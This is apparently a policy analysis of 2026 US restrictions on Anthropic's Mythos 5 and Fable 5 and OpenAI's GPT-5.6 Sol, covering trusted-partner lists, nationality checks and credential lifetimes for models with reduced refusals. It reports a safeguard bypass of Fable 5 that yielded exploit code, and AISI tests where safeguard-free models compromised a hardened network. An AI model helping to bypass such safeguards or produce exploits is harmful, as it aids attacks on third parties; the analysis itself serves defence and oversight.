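| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Project Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organizations | About 20 approved customers |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organizations | Approved customers |
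| July 8 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organizations | Cleared for broad release |

About 200 firms had access to Mythos models earlier in June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The June 26 approval covered more than 100 companies and institutions, as *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports.

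Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. That order makes sense as access control, because the government could check a list of organizations that defend critical infrastructure, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol after two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government issued no formal order. It had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

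Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government which partners were participating. But Quartz (2026) reports a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably more reliable, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to employees.

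### Why Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone

Anthropic first said it had to disable the models for all customers to ensure compliance. On June 30, it explained more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The information an online service normally has about its users doesn't establish their nationality. A network address suggests where a user is, so a Canadian engineer working in Texas looks the same as an American colleague. A billing address or phone number suggests where someone lives. Anthropic could have asked users their nationality, but anyone could have lied.

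Even the identity checks OpenAI uses for individuals in its cyber program wouldn't have been enough, because a person can pass them with an ID that doesn't show citizenship, such as an ordinary driver's license. A passport is better evidence, but Anthropic would have had to collect passports from users of a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. With a month's notice, it might have done this for some business customers and maintained their access.

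### What a nationality check would require

For employees who use single sign-on, the employer could do most of the checking. Its personnel department would review each person's documents and record the result in the company's identity system, which would pass a yes or no to the developer at sign-in. The developer wouldn't need to see any passports, but it would have to trust the employer's records. The employer would have to update them when an employee's status changed, for example after becoming a US citizen.

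Contractors are harder to check because the staffing firm, not the customer, usually holds their documents. The customer would need the firm to confirm each person's status and report changes, and a subcontractor would add another company to the chain.

A shared API key can't support the rule because the developer can't tell which requests come from a team's one Canadian tester. The firm could create a second key for its American testers only, but a colleague could still borrow it.

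Automated work raises a different problem, because a program that scans code every night has no nationality. The company would have to consider the nationality of the people who can change the program and those who read its reports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that a broad reading of the order could require licenses when foreign persons receive a model's output remotely or maintain the systems that run it. Under that reading, a company could violate the order by emailing a scan report to an engineer in Toronto without a license.

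After the order, another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, published *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls could be useful if the government issues a similar order, but they would mean storing sensitive personal data for a rule that no longer applies.

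### How export rules treat foreign employees

Companies that work with controlled technology already have to consider nationality. Under US export rules, giving such technology or its source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If an Indian engineer at a US chip company needs a controlled design, the company checks whether sending the design to India would require a license. If it would, the company can apply for one or deny the engineer access to the design.

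Export law treats permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum as US persons, not foreign persons. Anthropic described the June order as covering any "foreign national", while Mayer Brown uses the export-law term "foreign person". The government did not publish the order, so a company with many permanent residents on its staff could not easily tell whether those employees had to stop work.

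This system works best when a company knows which files it controls and which employees need them. Getting a license and setting up separate storage before anyone starts work can take weeks. The June order applied immediately to a service already in use. It also covered every nationality, whereas whether someone needs an ordinary license depends on the country.

The order also broke with the government's earlier position on cloud services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. A company that relied on those opinions had no export-control reason to ask online customers their nationality, which helps explain why Anthropic couldn't check it. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote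 access, which suggests the department may not already have had that power.

Commerce imposed the rule through an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has often used these letters to stop sales of chip equipment to specific Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the rule, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's legal powers.

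The June 26 letter removed most of the practical difficulty by exempting the trusted partners and their foreign employees and letting Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic then had to check only whether an account belonged to an approved organization, which its existing controls could do. The June 30 letter removed the license requirement, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

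### The security case for the order

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) says the report made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Mayer Brown is skeptical about the legal basis but thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual support. The Atlantic Council cites an unnamed White House official who described export controls as "a last resort", used only after hours of pleading had failed to win Anthropic's cooperation.

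Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing special. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside specialists agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. He said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that at least 100 AI executives, security experts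 and academics wrote to the government to express concern.

These objections are convincing about the reported bypass but less convincing about future ones. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a method that defeated all its safeguards could give the public access to much more dangerous abilities. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find such a method eventually. Before the restoration, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

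Nationality was still a poor test of who might misuse the models. The rule kept out British hospital staff and Canadian programmers but would have let an American criminal stay. A foreign intelligence service could also have used a stolen American account or paid an American to open one. A nationality check might have made this more expensive, but an intelligence service could have afforded it more easily than any other user.

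The government said it wanted to limit GPT-5.6 Sol so that it could test the model's security before a wider release. OpenAI had found that Sol did not reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, but acknowledged that tests can't capture every way of combining a model with other tools. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but objected to making it permanent, because that would keep the best tools from defenders and other users.

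### The list of trusted partners

The term "trusted partner" comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Summaries differ on who chooses the partners. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls them "government-selected", while the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says developers may work with the government to identify them.

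By July, the administration appeared to be deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and Daybreak. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' AI releases. Both accounts could be true if officials choose the early users without formally approving the release.

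The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework calls for developers to keep the models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. These requirements are sensible, but they apply after the users have been chosen. It remained unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner and whether foreign governments could.

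Companies still wanted to join. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reported widespread confusion about how the program worked. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House that month to publish the framework. Stan points out that large companies had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not.

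Secret criteria make it hard for a rejected company to know what to fix, and they make favoritism hard to detect. When the order came out, Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told PBS that the government could use its discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labeled a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes the administration, but outsiders couldn't rule out such a case without seeing the list.

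Developers' own vetting is more open than the government's at the application stage. OpenAI and Anthropic publish who can apply, what evidence applicants need and which uses they allow. A penetration testing firm can therefore read Anthropic's requirements and get an accreditation before applying. The government has published no equivalent for trusted partners.

The difference is smaller after a decision goes against the user. OpenAI doesn't explain failed identity checks and can suspend customers at its discretion, but a company it rejects can still apply to Anthropic. A company that the government keeps off its list may lose early access to both developers' models, so the case for a right of appeal is stronger.

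The Atlantic Council proposes rules for government orders that restrict a released model, and these rules would also suit a list of approved users. The government would publish its criteria, give notice before an order takes effect and provide a way to appeal the order or narrow its scope. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. The government would therefore have to justify continuing a restriction, much as a user whose approval expires has to show a continuing need for access.

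### The arrangement since July

The nationality rule ended on June 30, but the letter lifting the controls limited Mythos 5 to approved US organizations, according to the Atlantic Council. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, while an American at a French bank might not be able to. Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

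The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. At that time, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unresolved matters including which models the framework covers and the sharing of models with foreign governments.

The government has since turned to developers' internal controls. On December 3, officials met six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, that had signed a separate AI accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The commitments announced after the meeting don't include criteria for choosing trusted partners or a way to appeal a refusal.

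## How the requirements change with what a session can do

Companies usually secure a login to protect the data behind it. A thief who steals a credential for a restricted model can use the model to harm people who have no connection to it, even if the credential gives access to no confidential data. The rules for such a credential should be stricter when one session can do more harm, when the harm builds faster and when less of it can be reversed.

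### A stolen database login and stolen model access

Suppose a thief steals a login to a hospital's database and exports 200,000 patient records. The victims are the patients and the hospital. The export may take only minutes, but the harm has a limit, because a thief who already has every record gains little from another week of access. The hospital can also use its logs to identify and warn the patients whose records were taken.

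A thief with a credential for a restricted model gains almost nothing in the first few minutes. The harm builds as the model works, and it has no obvious limit because the thief can always pick another target. Most victims run vulnerable software, or depend on someone who does, and have no contract with the developer or the customer who lost the credential. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an AI-powered hack that took down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The article doesn't link that hack to a restricted model, but people claiming benefits would have suffered in the same way if a stolen credential had made it possible.

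One stolen model credential can also lead to many other break-ins. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarizes the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that 88% of incidents at large organizations began through four routes: misuse of valid accounts, phishing, attacks on public-facing applications, and attacks on remote services. A model with reduced refusals could help attackers with the last three.

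In both cases, revoking the credential ends the thief's access but doesn't recover what the thief has already taken. The hospital can restore altered records from a backup, but it can't retrieve the copies the thief made. An exploit works just as well after the developer revokes the credential used to produce it, and the thief can sell it to people who never had access to the model.

The exploit loses its value once the software's maintainers fix the flaw and users install the fix, so a developer that still has the thief's conversations could find the exploit and alert the maintainers. If only the customer has the conversations, the customer has to do this or hand them over. Alerting the maintainers also helps only if users patch quickly. The NCSC now advises organizations to patch within hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), but the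 older equipment that runs factories and power networks is often hard to patch at all.

A thief copying a database may finish before any credential expires, so limiting how much one login can export often helps more than shortening the credential's lifetime. A thief using a model to attack a company usually needs longer, so expiry and revocation are more likely to interrupt the attack.

### How quickly a model can break into a network

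The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long such an attack can take. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. According to Engadget, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

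The simulated company does sensitive research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate domains. It uses single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. Each model started on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no login. The model had to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them. AISI told the models only the goal and did not deliberately build in a way to reach it.

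| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, was watching the network. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly with the simulation's virtual machines. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organizations rely on cloud services. AISI had intended the models to break into the network's outward-facing machines first, but a router error let them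 reach the protected internal systems directly. AISI described this starting position as "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

Lack of internet access also limited the models, and AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding them could improve their results.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the Elite category.

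The most important test condition for access control is that AISI turned off the safeguards. An ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra account provides a model that normally refuses to attack a network. A thief with a Daybreak Red credential can get the same model with reduced refusals, which is closer to what AISI tested, although OpenAI keeps some safeguards on. The figures of 15 hours and $168 are therefore a better guide to what a thief could do with a Red credential than with an ordinary account.

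### How long a thief can use a stolen credential

Suppose a credential has a lifetime L and someone steals it at a random moment during that time. The owner or the developer detects and stops the misuse after a time D. The exposure window ends at expiry or detection, whichever comes first.

Take a 90-day key and a D of 14 days, about as long as the group in the Mythos Preview case had access. If the theft happens in the key's last 14 days, the key expires before anyone notices. The chance of this is 14 in 90, and the thief then has 7 days on average. If the theft happens any earlier, the thief has the full 14 days. Whenever L is at least as long as D, the same reasoning gives:

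```
mean exposure = (D/L) × (D/2)  +  ((L − D)/L) × D
              = D − D²/(2L)
```

When L is shorter than D, the credential always expires before detection. The exposure therefore lasts for the time left on the credential, which ranges from zero to L and averages L/2.

| Credential lifetime | Mean exposure if detection takes 14 days | Mean exposure if detection takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 12.9 days | 23.9 hours |
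| 30 days | 10.7 days | 23.6 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 22.3 hours |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Moderately shortening a key's lifetime achieves little. A company that replaces its 90-day keys with 30-day keys triples its rotation work and shortens the mean exposure by only about two days. If it kept the 90-day keys and halved its detection time to 7 days, the mean would fall to 6.7 days. Lifetime matters much more once it is shorter than the detection time. The mean exposure then no longer depends on detection, so a stolen 12-hour token is exposed for an average of 6 hours even if nobody notices the theft.

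The calculation assumes that theft is equally likely at every moment. But keys may leak more often on their first day, when someone copies them into a program's settings or emails them to a colleague. A thief who steals a seven-day key on its first day can use it for almost the whole week.

The averages also assume that the thief starts at once. A patient thief with a 90-day key could wait for a holiday weekend, when nobody is watching, but a thief with a 12-hour token has to use it that day. The averages therefore somewhat understate the value of short lifetimes.

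D covers the time until the credential stops working, including the delay before revocation takes effect. D varies from theft to theft, and using the average detection time in the formula slightly overstates the length of the exposure. The most important assumption is that the thief cannot renew the credential.

### When a short lifetime doesn't help

An approved user who shares access can renew the credential whenever it expires, so the exposure lasts for the whole of D whether the credential lasts 90 days or one hour. D may also be longer than for a theft, because the account owner has no reason to report anything.

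When a program exchanges proof of its identity for a short-lived token, OpenAI does not issue a second credential for renewing it. To get another token, the program must present a valid identity statement or certificate again. A thief who copied only the token therefore loses access when it expires, but one who controls the server where the program runs can repeat the exchange.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a similar system, in which an administrator can set a token's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, with a default of one hour. A token can't last more than twice the time left on the identity statement used to obtain it. Anthropic's software tries to renew the token two minutes before it expires, and rereads the statement from a file each time. This is convenient for the program's owner, but malware that can read the file could also use the statement to get new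 tokens.

A company can also be wrong about which credential it is using. If someone leaves an old API key in a program's settings, Anthropic's software uses it without warning and ignores the short-lived tokens. The company might believe its mean exposure is 30 minutes when the program is still using a key that never expires. Anthropic tells customers to remove the old key everywhere the program runs and then revoke it. In OpenAI's Codex, the short-lived method takes priority over an API key, but a forgotten key still works for anyone who has a copy.

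Some harmful tasks are also quick enough to finish before a short-lived credential expires. If a task takes time T and the credential lasts for time L, a thief who steals the credential at a random moment can finish the task with probability (L − T)/L, provided nobody detects the theft sooner. For a one-hour task and a 12-hour token, the probability is about 92%. The mean exposure of 6 hours seems safe only for harm that takes days.

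The same formula applies to the AISI result. The fastest run, at about 5.3 hours, would finish before a stolen 12-hour token expired in 56% of cases. A median run would take longer than 12 hours, but it would finish before a stolen seven-day key expired in 91% of cases. With one-hour tokens, a thief would need at least six for the fastest run. The thief could save the work between tokens, so the attack would still be possible, but each further theft would be another chance of discovery.

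### Limiting harm per hour

When a credential can't expire fast enough, a developer or customer can limit what a thief can do with it each hour. Spending caps are the simplest way, but attacks are cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour, so a $5,000 monthly budget would pay for nearly 30 such runs.

A daily cap works better. If a company's nightly code scan costs $20, the company could set the cap at $30. A median attack would take about six days even if the thief used the whole cap, which would leave more time to detect the thief. A cap is less useful for a penetration testing firm, whose legitimate runs may cost as much as a criminal's. The cap also needs adjusting for each new model, because a budget that covered one median run on GPT-6 Astra would cover two and a half on GPT-6.2 Astra.

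Rate limits have a similar effect. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, or about 79,000 a minute. A limit of 20,000 a minute would make that run take about 61 hours, if the limit counted tokens the same way. Limits on the number of requests are less precise, because one request can involve far more work than another. None of these limits would do much to stop a thief who needs only one short answer, such as a working exploit for a flaw that is already public.

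Requiring approval for risky actions affects what the model can do rather than how fast it works. OpenAI advises customers to pause an agent's ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and to separately limit which files and networks the agent can reach. An intruder who takes over a customer's agent would face both controls. But a thief who copies the API key can connect the model to tools on another computer, without the customer's approval step. For the most dangerous models, the model's developer would have to run the tools itself and require approval there. Even then, the thief could ask for an exploit as text and run it elsewhere.

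A developer can also reduce what the model will do for a suspicious account without cutting off access. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk. A developer could extend this to restricted models by restoring ordinary refusals as soon as a key is used in an unusual way. A false alarm would inconvenience a legitimate tester much less than suspending the whole account, so the developer could act on weaker evidence. This would shorten D for the most harmful requests.

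### Requirements by misuse potential

The table sorts credentials by what they give access to, so GPT-6.2 Astra with its ordinary safeguards can belong in a lower column than the same model with reduced refusals. "Standard" marks a rule contained in a standard, "developer" marks a rule that a developer applies to at least some users, and "inferred" marks a judgement based on the calculations and cases discussed so far. The choice of column is always an inference, because no standard assigns AI models to these levels.

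For ordinary models, developers leave much to the customer. The French company Mistral, for example, lets administrators set a maximum lifetime for new API keys. Its *API key expiration policy* explains that the setting is off by default and doesn't affect existing keys, even those without an expiry date.

| Requirement | Low misuse potential | High misuse potential | Critical misuse potential |
|---|---|---|---|
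| Lifetime of a person's sign-in | 30 days (standard: recommended at NIST level 1) | 12 hours (standard: NIST level 3) | 12 hours, with a touch of the hardware key before reduced refusals begin (inferred) |
| Lifetime of a program's credential | No maximum unless the customer sets one (developer: Mistral) | 7 days (developer: Anthropic for Defense Access, until December 15, 2026) | 1 hour (inferred) |
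| Rotation trigger | A suspected leak, and an interval based on risk (standard: PCI DSS) | Also the departure of anyone who shared the credential (standard: NIST) | Also the end of the job, or a breach at a supplier that handled the credential (inferred) |
| Device binding | None (standard: NIST level 1) | Hardware-backed passkey for individuals (developer: OpenAI) | Hardware key for every person and a certificate for every program (inferred) |
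| Network limits | None (inferred) | Approved addresses for API requests (inferred) | Approved addresses for API requests by default (developer: OpenAI for GPT-6 Cyber) |
| Log content | Event, time, place, source, outcome and identity (standard: NIST) | Also prompts and responses, for 30 days (developer: Anthropic) | Also the approved job and the agent's actions (inferred) |
| Speed of revocation | One business day after a departure (developer: OpenAI for its suppliers) | Automatic suspension when activity passes a threshold (developer: OpenAI) | Effective from the next request (inferred) |

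Even AISI's fastest run would outlast several tokens with the one-hour lifetime in the last column. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer tokens that expire this quickly, so a developer could require them without inventing anything. The seven-day limit in the middle column reflects what one developer does, but it is weaker because it would leave a thief enough time for several attacks.

Giving every program a certificate would address the main weakness of short-lived tokens, which is that anyone who holds one can use it. In one method OpenAI supports, a program uses a digital certificate to get a token, then sends both the token and a certificate with its requests. If a developer accepted requests only in this form, a thief who copied the token without the certificate's private key couldn't use it. For apps on Apple devices, Anthropic's *Authentication* describes tokens that the service issues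 only to a genuine installation of the customer's app.

AISI's result is a reason to put GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals in the same column as GPT-6 Cyber and require the same allowlist for it.

Other ordinary rules apply whatever the model can do. Every user should have an individual account, someone should review the list of users, and the service should check on each request whether the account may use that particular model. The per-request check requires no extra work from users, so there is no reason to limit it to the most dangerous models.

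### Whether strict rules push defenders away

Strict rules can leave the developer with less control than looser ones, because they can lead honest people to break them. If a tester loses a hardware key during an emergency and account recovery takes two days, a colleague may lend them a login. A team with more testers than approved seats may share one account all year. The log then records the wrong person, and the unapproved access lasts until somebody notices, because the approved user keeps renewing the credential.

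This is a good argument against rules that create repeated work, but many of the controls in the table create very little. A program's owner doesn't notice a one-hour token that the software renews in the background. A seven-day key that someone has to replace by hand is more trouble and protects less. An IP allowlist takes effort to set up and then needs attention only when the company's network changes. Developers should be more sparing with repeated identity checks and with human approval of routine actions.

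Background renewal needs an identity system that can verify the program's identity, and an independent researcher with a laptop may not have one. Anthropic still recommends ordinary API keys for scripts and local development. A developer could issue such researchers a 12-hour token after they sign in with a hardware key, so they would only need to touch the key once at the start of each working day. Developers could also let teams add a colleague for one day at short notice, so that getting approved access is quicker than borrowing a login.

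The other worry is that defenders will switch to models with fewer restrictions, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a credential. A defender who switches usually gets a weaker model, and the developer can no longer see any misuse. But criminals can download open-weight models too, so a stolen credential enables less additional harm. Haigh cited AISI reporting that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and expected them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

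Strict rules for a model are most useful while no comparable model is freely available. According to AISI, the then-new Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier AISI range, a small and weakly defended network, in April, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed a much harder range in every attempt. Once anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview, seat limits and weekly keys for Mythos Preview will mostly inconvenience defenders.

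A developer should relax the rules after tests show that open-weight models have caught up, not on a date fixed in advance. In an earlier comparison, AISI found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, but cautioned that this didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.
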